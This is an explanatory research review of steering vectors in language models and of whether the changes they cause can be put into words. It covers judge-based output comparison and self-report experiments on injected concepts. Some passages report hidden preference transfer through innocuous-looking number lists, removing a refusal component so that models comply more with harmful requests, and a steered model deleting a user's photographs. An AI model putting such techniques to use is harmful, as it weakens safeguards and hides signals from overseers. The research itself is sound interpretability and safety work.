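# Putting steering vectors into words: a test of whether their targets can be described

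## What is a steering vector, and when would its target count as ineffable?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what the model writes. A steered model may answer more cheerfully or more angrily, or keep bringing up weddings. People usually get such changes by asking for them in a prompt. But researchers use a vector for some targets because they believe those targets can't be described well in words. They have many examples of the target, but nobody can say what the examples have in common.

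We can test that belief by trying to describe the vector in words and checking whether the description, used as a prompt, has the same effect as the vector. A proper test requires some idea of what the vector is and a fairly exact definition of "no good verbal description".

### Adding a direction to a running model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The lists then pass through a series of layers. At every token position, each layer computes an update from the lists at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible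 next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each list holds 1,600 numbers. An activation is therefore a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a steering vector is an arrow in the same space. Steering adds the arrow to the point:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive in place of h. Steering requires no retraining, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

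In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector from a single pair of words by subtracting the model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". Adding the vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the most effective layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

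Two words are a thin sample, and much later work averages over many texts. The usual recipe gives a difference-in-means vector. Collect n texts that show the target and m texts that don't, run them all through the model, record the activation at one chosen layer and position, and subtract one average from the other. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

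v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yⱼ)

where the xᵢ are the target texts and the yⱼ the contrasting ones.

In a two-dimensional example, two cheerful replies give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2), and two flat replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). If the model's activation partway through a new reply is (0, 2), steering at strength 1.5 moves the activation to (0, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 1) = (3, 3.5). A strength of −1 would move it to (−2, 1), away from the cheerful examples.

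Suppose the first number tracks cheerfulness and the second tracks length, though in a real model a single number is unlikely to have such a clear meaning. The cheerful replies happened to be longer, so the vector has a 1 in its second slot and will also lengthen replies. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of examples, including unwanted ones. A change that the vector's name doesn't describe is called an off-target effect.

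The steering strength also needs tuning. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate text that a model wrote while steered toward one of six emotions. Strengths around 0.15 on their scale made the emotion stronger and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and very small for surprise.

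Researchers also look for directions with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

### Why anyone thinks words fall short

When a target has an ordinary name, steering vectors rarely outperform a prompt. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, reports that steering vectors and related methods perform worse than plain prompting on AxBench, a benchmark whose targets come with written descriptions (for example, always mention the Golden Gate Bridge). Wu also calculates that a 400-token instruction adds well under 1% to the computation once the whole text reaches a few thousand tokens. Wu still sees a safety reason to use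 methods that act on activations, because users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt.

So vectors seem naturally suited to targets without a name. Diallo and colleagues say one advantage of vectors is that they can reproduce stylistic differences that are "difficult to verbalize explicitly". Their own experiment can't support this claim, because its targets, joy, anger and disgust, are very easy to put into words.

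Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, come closer. Their target is one person's writing style, defined only by that person's past writing. For each past text, they had a general-purpose model write a generic response to the same request, ran both versions through the model they meant to steer, and averaged the differences in its activations to get the vector. Steering raised a score of overlap with the user's real text from 0.251 to 0.283 on tweet paraphrasing, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 on writing abstracts. Their main comparison sets the vector against retrieving the user's old texts and against fine-tuning the model on them. None of their conditions puts a written description of the user's style in the prompt.

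The inference is that words are not enough to describe the target, because a set of examples defines it, a vector built from those examples produces it, and nobody has a good description of it.

Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, makes a general version of the argument by contrasting telling a generative model what you want with showing it. A film editor who keeps one take in ten can point to the good takes but can't write down the rule for choosing them. Rajendran's experiments use generators of images and crystal structures, so they provide little evidence about language models. The example also shows only that the editor can't state the rule, which leaves open whether someone else could. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) addresses the same problem in writing, where users may feel that a text sounds like them but struggle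 to say why. Its solution is a prompt that includes a sample of the style and instructs the model to analyse the sample's register (roughly, the kind of language it uses) before rewriting anything.

The weak step is the last one, from "nobody has a description" to "no description would do".

### Four things "ineffable" can mean

Ineffability has been a philosopher's subject for a long time, and two distinctions from outside AI carry over. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, treat it as a matter of degree: some percepts and concepts resist language more than others. Gäb (2020), in *Ineffability*, separates a weak kind, which comes from the gaps in a particular language, from a strong kind, which comes from the limits of the mind that uses it. Steering vectors call for a finer division, because here the words have a job to do. Someone who calls a vector's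 target ineffable could mean that:

1. no single word or short phrase for it exists;
2. no describer so far has found a description, where a describer is whatever produces the text: a person, a second model, or the steered model itself;
3. no readable description, of any length, works as a prompt;
4. no prompt of any kind works, including strings of tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

The best-known argument that we lack words for some machine concepts comes from Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. Their premise is that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks. Even where the two seem to share a concept, such as sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues expect a close look to reveal differences. Using a familiar human word for a machine's concept can then lead researchers to see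 what they hoped to see. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, since a system that outplays every human presumably has concepts that no human has. They propose coining new words for such concepts, including by neologism learning, which trains the embedding of a new token on examples while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Hewitt and colleagues draw an analogy with words that don't translate. Korean has "jeong", an affection that develops only over time and through shared experience, sometimes with hate mixed in. English has no word for it, and "affection" misses most of the meaning, but the English description in the previous sentence conveys a good deal of it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may be possible for any concept, though a long and cumbersome one. They object that relying on such descriptions is impractical. If we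 had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, it would be even harder to say "houseboat". That's a good reason to coin words, but it's no reason to think that existing words can't describe the concept in a paragraph, which would fit easily into a prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues give a move in Go as an example of something whose description nobody has found. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol. Almost nine years later, they wrote that the general concept behind the move was "yet to be understood". But they also note that researchers extracted chess concepts new to human players from AlphaZero, a related program, and succeeded in teaching them to four top grandmasters. People can learn concepts that were alien to them, so the lack of a description today is little evidence that nobody will find one later.

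Failure to describe a target may depend more on the describer than on the target. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that samples several drafts from a model, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, has a second model label them, and offers them to the writer as sliders. Of 16 people who tried it, 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Yet the sliders had labels, so words for the changes were available even though the writers hadn't come up with them.

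Changing the describer can also help when the describer is a machine. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, worked with vectors that summarise the style of a text, which come from a separate model and are not steering vectors. They had language models write 1.8 million responses to known style instructions, then trained a decoder to recover the instruction from the vector. The decoder's prompts beat those that a language model produced by looking at the text directly. Some of that success was to be expected, because every synthetic text had been written to an instruction. Human writing, which had no such instruction, was a fairer test, and the decoder's prompts still brought the model's output 26% closer to the target style. Testing only the weaker describer would therefore have overstated how hard these styles are to put into words.

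Response length provides a case for the third sense, in which words for the target exist but don't work. Hewitt and colleagues asked a Gemma model, one of Google's open models, for responses of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000. The model never complied with the instructions they tested. When they replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a new token trained on examples of compliance, many more responses met the limit. So the model could write at the requested length, but a clear request didn't make it do so. This result covers only one phrasing on one model, which is far too little to show that every readable prompt would fail. Even if every one did, some unreadable string might succeed.

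Turner and colleagues conjecture a case of the fourth sense. They imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Nothing in its training data was both eloquent and mathematical, so an accurate imitator gives such text a low probability, and "there may exist no prompt" that elicits it. Adding activations might switch on both abilities together. This is a thought experiment, and they offer no model in which they searched for such a prompt and found none. Mishra and colleagues prove a related claim, that steered activations almost surely don't match those produced by any prompt. Their proof concerns the model's internal state and leaves open whether some prompt yields the same text.

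Both of those targets are easy to name in plain English, as "between 600 and 1,000 words" and "eloquent mathematical prose." If a prompt containing these phrases fails, the problem may be the model's ability to follow the request rather than the wording.

### The round-trip test

It is better to judge a description by its effect than by reading it, because a sentence can sound right and be wrong about what the vector does. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) use such a test, called "plug-in evaluation", for newly trained words. They ask the model what the new word means, replace the word in the prompt with the answer, and measure whether the answer produces the behaviour. For a steering vector, the round-trip test has three steps.

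1. Give a describer the vector, or text that the model wrote under its influence, and obtain a description of what the vector does. This text is the verbalization.
2. Switch the vector off, put the verbalization into the prompt of the unsteered model, and ask the same questions as before.
3. Score the steered answers, the prompted answers and the model's ordinary answers on the same measure, and compare how far the vector and the description each moved the model from its ordinary behaviour.

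If a readable description affects the model as much as the vector did, and in the same way, the target is not ineffable in the second, third or fourth sense for that model and measure, though it may still lack a short name.

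## What can be learned by comparing steered and unsteered outputs?

The round-trip test starts with a description, and the easiest way to get one is to compare what the model writes with and without the vector, without examining the vector's numbers. The model answers the same questions under both conditions, and a second language model, called the judge, reads both sets of answers and describes how they differ. The judge doesn't need access to the first model's activations.

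### From two sets of answers to a tested description

The problem of describing how two collections of text differ is older than most work on steering. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) searched for a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true of one collection more often than of the other. If the collections are steered and unsteered answers, the statement describes the vector's effect.

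A judge will nearly always propose some difference, even between two sets that differ only by chance. The proposal therefore needs a test on questions the judge hasn't seen. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, work this out in detail for comparing any model with a modified copy of itself. Applied to a steering vector, their procedure would run as follows:

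1. Collect questions on many subjects and group similar ones together.
2. Have the model answer each question with the vector and without it, under the same sampling settings.
3. For each group, show the judge about 20 pairs of answers and ask for a statement of how they differ.
4. Take the remaining questions in the group and show a second judge one answer at a time, without revealing whether it is steered. This judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the steered side of the description.
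5. Keep the description if steered answers score reliably higher, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

The correction matters because, of a hundred worthless descriptions tested at the usual 5% threshold, about five would pass by luck.

To test whether the procedure finds real differences, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model one of 36 personas by adding an instruction to its prompt. The judges saw only the answers, and the questions had been written to probe other personas. In each of the four runs per persona, at least one description named the right persona. On average, 65% of the question groups produced such a description, so a test with only one group would often have missed the persona.

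Descriptions that missed the persona also did well on the held-out questions. Pope and colleagues measured how often a random answer from the steered model outscores a random answer from the original, so guessing would give 50%. Descriptions that named the persona reached 96%, and those that didn't reached 90%. Most of the misses named something related but vaguer. Suppose a vector makes a model dryly ironic, and the judge describes the steered answers as "less enthusiastic". That description would separate the two sets very well, but as a prompt it would produce dull answers without irony. Passing the held-out test shows that a description is true of the steered answers, while the recovery share measures whether it can replace the vector.

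The 36 personas were also an easy case for this report's purposes, because each came from a written instruction, so a description that works as a prompt already existed. The experiment shows that judges can find such a description when one exists, but leaves open what happens with a vector built from examples.

Judges can also find changes nobody was looking for. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a copy in which they had edited ten facts. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire about the model's attitudes showed almost no change, but the judges found that the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the USSR, apparently because the edits involved facts such as the capital of Albania.

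In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used output comparison on vectors that had no label. They took 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and used the result as a steering vector. An AI agent then tried to work out what the training had been about from one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 everyday requests, along with lists of tokens associated with the vector. It got the broad subject right for 82% of the models, and for 91% when it could also put five prompts of its own to the models. Without the vector, an agent was right for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The token lists contributed to the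 agent's success, so the result doesn't isolate what can be learned from the outputs. The best agent earned a high grade for identifying the details of the training on only 30% of the models.

### Naming a direction by its effect

Sparse autoencoder features raise the same problem on a larger scale, because there are far too many for people to label. The usual method is to show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. This describes what triggers the feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards the idea of war. The feature seems to be about trade wars and bidding wars, so describing only its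 trigger or only its effect would be misleading.

They propose two methods that take little compute to describe how a feature affects the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other runs the model on random texts with the feature amplified and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

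To test a description, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two other features chosen at random, then asked a judge which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description. A judge guessing at random would be correct 33% of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge was correct 49% of the time with descriptions based on texts that trigger the feature, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Combining the methods raised this to roughly 66% at best. That is a clear improvement, but the test is easy, and even the best descriptions failed it about a third of the time.

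Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that descriptions built from tokens can only cover what tokens can express. A feature that tracks a word's position in the text, for example, may have no characteristic vocabulary. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a vector trained to help distinguish machine-written text from human writing. The tokens nearest to the vector explained its effect poorly, but running the model with the vector was more informative. The tokens that the vector affected most differently in the two kinds of text included "aforementioned" and "plethora", which suggests a link to formal writing.

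### Taking a steering vector apart

A difference-in-means vector often mixes several changes, for example when the cheerful examples used to build it are also longer. A judge asked for a single description may mention only one of these changes or merge them. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) divide the vector into parts and name each one, a procedure they call Steering Vector Dissection.

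The method starts with the two sets of examples that define the vector and records the model's activation at every token of every response. It pairs each activation from the target set with the most similar one from the contrasting set, then subtracts the second from the first. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so subtracting a close match should cancel much of the token's effect and leave the difference in context. This produces a large collection of small steering vectors instead of the usual single average.

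Hiramatsu and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 directions, compared with tens of thousands in autoencoders for general text, and it must rebuild each difference by adding together about four of them. When they passed the ordinary difference-in-means vectors through it, the rebuilt vectors pointed almost the same way as the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The 16 directions therefore account for most of the content of these vectors.

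Hiramatsu and colleagues name each direction by comparing outputs. They steer the model with one direction at a time on ten general instructions, and GPT-5.4 compares the answers with unsteered ones and proposes what the direction adds. A smaller judge then reads steered answers to 128 new instructions and gives each one an alignment score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it reflects the proposal. A direction is kept only if its average score is above 1, judges consider its description relevant to the target examples, and a majority of them vote that it is distinct from the others kept.

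Hiramatsu and colleagues ran the procedure on two contrasts: answers to medical research questions against answers to general instructions, and unsafe replies against safe ones. They used two layers in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of eight runs. Of the 128 candidate directions, 36 survived. Those from the medical contrast include cell-signalling terminology, descriptions of disease, and frequent use of the word "patients". As a check, they replaced the autoencoder's directions with randomly chosen differences from its training data, and only 13 of 128 survived. Removing a component that judges had named as refusal from the "unsafe" vector made both models comply more often with harmful requests when steering was applied at the earlier layer, but had little effect at the later one.

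The share of directions that can be put into words can't be estimated from the 36 out of 128 (28%) that passed the filter. The other 92 dropped out because they were off the subject, duplicated another direction, or had descriptions that fitted badly, and only the last reason bears on whether a direction can be described. To save money, Hiramatsu and colleagues scored only the directions whose descriptions the judges had already found relevant, so nobody knows how many of the rest had accurate descriptions. Some of the discarded directions had readable descriptions, including "Answer omits the requested details", which the judges chose for the refusal experiment by description alone.

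Looking only at the directions that survived the filter is worse, because the filter kept only those whose descriptions fit. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that some candidates may capture subtle shifts in style or tone, or just noise. These shifts in style and tone are what people mean when they call a vector's target ineffable, and a filter for nameable directions will tend to remove them. The missing directions may also matter to the whole vector, since rebuilding a difference-in-means vector took between 9 and 14 of the 16 directions, and only 2 to 7 per run survived with a name.

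The number of directions kept also depends on choices unrelated to language. A second run with a different random seed kept 43 directions instead of 36. In one of the eight settings, enlarging the autoencoder from 16 directions to 128 raised the number kept from 7 to 33. A usable estimate of how often vectors can be described would need an alignment score for every candidate before any filtering.

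### What the judge can't see

A judge can only report changes that appear in the answers it reads. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a side effect appears only when a prompt elicits it. For example, a vector that makes a model rude about opera will look harmless if none of the prompts are about music.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an original Gemma model with a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. They ran both on 1,000 prompts from real users and analyzed the answers using a language-model judge and a method that counts sparse autoencoder features. Both methods correctly identified the trained model's answers as shorter and worse, but neither detected the assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts were likely to bring out the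 assumption, and that it rarely showed even in the answers to those.

Rare effects are easy to miss for the same reason. Another of their models, trained on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice more often than the original. When this description applied, it always identified the right model, but it applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts. At that rate, a judge who reads 20 pairs of answers, as in Pope and colleagues' procedure, has about an even chance of seeing no examples. The same judge would almost certainly notice that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

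Scoring answers on a fixed list of behaviours can reveal small shifts that a judge would miss if asked an open question, though only in the behaviours on the list. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has a judge score every steered answer on 67 behaviours and measures how each score changes as the steering strength increases.

A single description also assumes that the vector does roughly the same thing in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features whose effects carry over between contexts from features whose effects are too diffuse to summarise simply. A good description of the effect also needn't identify the vector. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many directions produce equivalent behaviour, because many changes to the activations have no effect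 on the later layers' output. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the vector represents inside the model, but not for the round-trip test, which compares only behaviour.

The hardest effects to see are statistical patterns in text that looks unrelated to the target. Such patterns occur in subliminal learning, where a teacher model with some preference writes lists of numbers and a student model picks up the preference by training on them. In the original experiments, the preference came from a prompt, such as one telling the teacher that it loves owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried this with 16 animals and found that the preferences the student picked up were generally those that a difference-in-means vector could also produce.

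In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained each vector to make the model give a particular answer, either an animal or a sentence such as "AI is superior to humans". They added the vector directly to the teacher while it wrote lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away any output that contained anything else. Students trained on 10,000 of these lists named the target animal much more often than before training, in all four models tested.

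The steered lists look like any other random numbers to a reader, so a judge would have nothing to describe, but they do carry information about the steering vector. When Morgulis and Hewitt trained a new vector from scratch to make the model reproduce the lists, it pointed in a similar direction to the original. In DeepSeek-7B, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.86 for cats and 0.59 for owls, compared with nearly zero when the new vector was trained on unsteered lists. Other signals may be harder to recover, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that some important properties of such data may not be visible even in a model's activations.

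The same vectors became easy to interpret once the questions changed. Morgulis and Hewitt added each recovered vector while the model answered 20 short questions that don't suggest a topic, such as "Who are you?" and "What is this?" *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) similarly steers a model while it describes a blank image, and uses the resulting description. Because a vector has no visible effect when added too weakly and produces gibberish when added too strongly, Morgulis and Hewitt tried strengths from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-4o the whole transcript. At strength 7, one model answered by repeating that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, which was the target.

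A second judge compared each guess with the true target on a scale from 0 to 3. In DeepSeek-7B, eight of the nine animals scored 3 and the ninth scored 2.88. Whole sentences were less reliable. The vector for "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end" averaged only 1.5. Poor recovery of the vector may explain that score, since its similarity to the original was only 0.48. But it can't explain why a vector for a sentence about self-harm scored 2.25 with a similarity of 0.87, when the owl vector scored 3 with a similarity of 0.59. Morgulis and Hewitt caution that not every steering vector corresponds to a neat word or phrase. Some guesses missed the target even though all of their vectors were trained to have one that could be put into words.

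## Can a model say what an injected vector is doing to it?

A researcher can ask the steered model to describe the change, instead of passing its answers to a second model. The researcher adds the vector while the model answers a question about its own state, such as whether it notices anything unusual, or about the instruction it seems to be following. The question about an instruction suits a round-trip test well because a good answer is already a prompt. The researcher also has to choose a layer, a strength, and the tokens at which to add the vector. They can add it to the question alone or to every token of the answer as well, but the second option also changes the answer's wording.

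A steered model might notice that someone has interfered with its activations, name the concept that the vector stands for, or describe how the vector changes its behaviour. It may be able to do one of these without the others. A model steered towards the sea could fail to notice any interference and still write "I bring up the ocean in every answer", which is the kind of description a round-trip test needs. It could also correctly report interference but name the wrong concept. Researchers have mostly studied noticing and naming, so there is much less evidence on whether models can describe how a vector changes their behaviour.

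### Injected thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey chose 50 words at random and built a vector for each by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracting the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection lasted from just before the question until the end of the answer.

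An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. Without the rule about order, a model could write an odd word, read it back, and infer that someone had steered it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When no vector was injected, Anthropic's public models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

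The best results came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and strengths of 2 and 4. With weaker vectors, the model usually denied that anything had happened. With stronger ones, it wrote about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced gibberish. The vector visibly affected some denials. Under the "ocean" vector, the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey added a vector for amphitheatres at a later layer, the model first denied any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then changed its answer.

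The result also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the vector.

A model may name the concept behind a vector without describing the vector's effect. In one of Lindsey's examples, a vector built from text in capital letters led Opus 4.1 to report a thought related to loudness or shouting. That is a good guess at the concept, but if the vector makes ordinary answers come out in capitals, an instruction to be loud may not do the same.

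### What a "yes" is worth

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models could often tell that something was unusual but usually couldn't tell what it was. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without a vector. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, with no apparent relation to the injected concept.

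Even a "yes" needs checking, because the vector might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) applies this control to Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concludes that yes-or-no detection tests are confounded in small models.

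Control questions with obvious answers may also be too easy. Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and at one setting it said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own injected thoughts, so some of the effect remained after these controls. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

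Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting anything strange, regardless of its cause. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When they offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, both models still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose injected thought, and Qwen mostly chose no interference.

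This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but it barely weakens the round-trip test. The model only has to describe the effect correctly, even if it can't tell whether text or a vector is acting on it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models have some access to the intervention itself. Zou and colleagues gave a model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them, and asked for the label of the altered token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer. The concept "bread" is unrelated to the label "6", so the vector can't produce the right answer by making related words more likely. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the models'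 ability, because Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same size, the models did worse than chance. The experiment shows that a model can locate a change, but it wasn't designed to test whether the model can say what the change is.

### When the vector supplies the words

Naming a concept is much easier to explain without introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that is asked what it is thinking about while a vector pushes it to say "love". The model starts with "I am thinking about", and the vector then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is correct, but the model may have had no representation of its own state before it finished the sentence. The steering contaminates the description by changing its words, and this leakage affects any description that a model writes while steered.

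Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested naming separately from noticing by writing the start of the model's answer themselves. They wrote that the model had detected an injected thought and stopped just before the concept's name. Across 100 concepts, Gemma3-27B completed the answer with the right concept 58% of the time. Without the prewritten opening, it claimed to detect an injected thought only 40% of the time. The researchers then found internal features that promote the default answer "No" and reset them to their unsteered values. Detection fell to 10%, but naming with the prewritten opening fell only to 46%, so most of the ability to name the concept didn't depend on the ability to notice it.

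So a researcher who wants a description may do better to ask for one without first asking whether anything is there. Some denials also seem to come from training rather than a lack of information. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that governs refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, though the model also gave false alarms in 7% of trials without a vector. The rate at which it both noticed the vector and named its concept rose from 5% to 24%.

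The most obvious way to reduce leakage is to switch the vector off before the model answers. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection barely changed. Mentions of the injected concept fell sharply for vectors added in roughly the second half of the layers they tested, which suggests that continued steering had been supplying the word. Mentions showed no clear drop for vectors added at earlier layers.

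A vector still has some influence after it is switched off, because later tokens draw on the stored activations of earlier ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, almost the same as without a vector. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability to 39.9% with a vector and 0.8% without one. The same document made a Llama model less accurate.

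Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, predictions read from one of its last layers were correct almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this could still be leakage, since the stored activations might make the related option more likely. So a correct choice doesn't show whether the model recognised its own state.

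*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) measured how much leakage contributes. Ferrara steered models with vectors for pain, sadness or fear while they answered neutral tasks, then asked them in a new turn what, if anything, had changed. In one condition, Ferrara reapplied the vector to the earlier text. In the other, the model saw only the text it had written. Anything a model could infer from its own words should appear in both conditions. In the smaller models, Ferrara compared 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength. In 106 of them, the model was never right with the vector and wrong with only the text on the same trial.

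Ferrara then left the vector on during the report. At the highest strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 38% of its reports about itself. The same steered model also named pain 38% of the time when it judged the emotional tone of neutral passages presented as someone else's. Its self-reports are therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, since the vector affected whatever the model was writing about. The two rates did not always match. Under the fear vector, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37% of reports about itself but in only 7.5% of its judgements of the neutral passages.

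An unsteered model that read the pain-steered answers recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. In most cases, this outside reader described the vector better than the steered model did. But the steered models did contain the information. After Ferrara trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to report the vector, they identified it correctly on every held-out task, so their earlier failure to report it is weak evidence about whether words for it exist.

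Ferrara's scoring also shows the problem with treating a vector's name as the right answer. When Llama continued sentences ending in "I feel:" under the pain vector, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none for physical pain. A model that called itself self-critical would get no credit for naming pain, yet its answer might make a better prompt. The name also doesn't describe how the vector affects choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness vector.

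### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to notice and name injected concepts. Half of the training examples contained a vector that the model had to identify, and a quarter contained a vector for one concept with a prompt suggesting another. The rest contained either random noise or no vector. The researchers added each vector only at the last token of the prompt, so it didn't act directly on the words of the answer.

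On 121 concepts that weren't in the training data, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 8% to 96%, and it named the right concept 71% of the time. None of the seven models gave false alarms on trials without a vector in this test. But Llama 3 8B reached only 43% detection and 29% naming. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no vectors at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at strength 2. When trained and tested with vectors injected a quarter of the way through its layers, Gemma reported a vector on every trial, even when there was none.

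Training makes naming far more reliable, but apparently only for vectors that resemble those in the training data. When vectors made by other methods pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, Gemma detected about 90% or more of them. It detected only 1% of vectors made by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in a set of activations. All the training concepts also had names. A vector built from one person's writing, the kind whose target people call ineffable, could fall outside what the model has learned to report.

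Training also changes the model. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83% to 13%, though slightly weakening the added training recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. The trained model was also easier to steer. Vectors favouring a wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time, up from 14%. A vector may therefore behave differently in the trained model, so a round-trip test should try the description on the original model.

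### Describing a blank image

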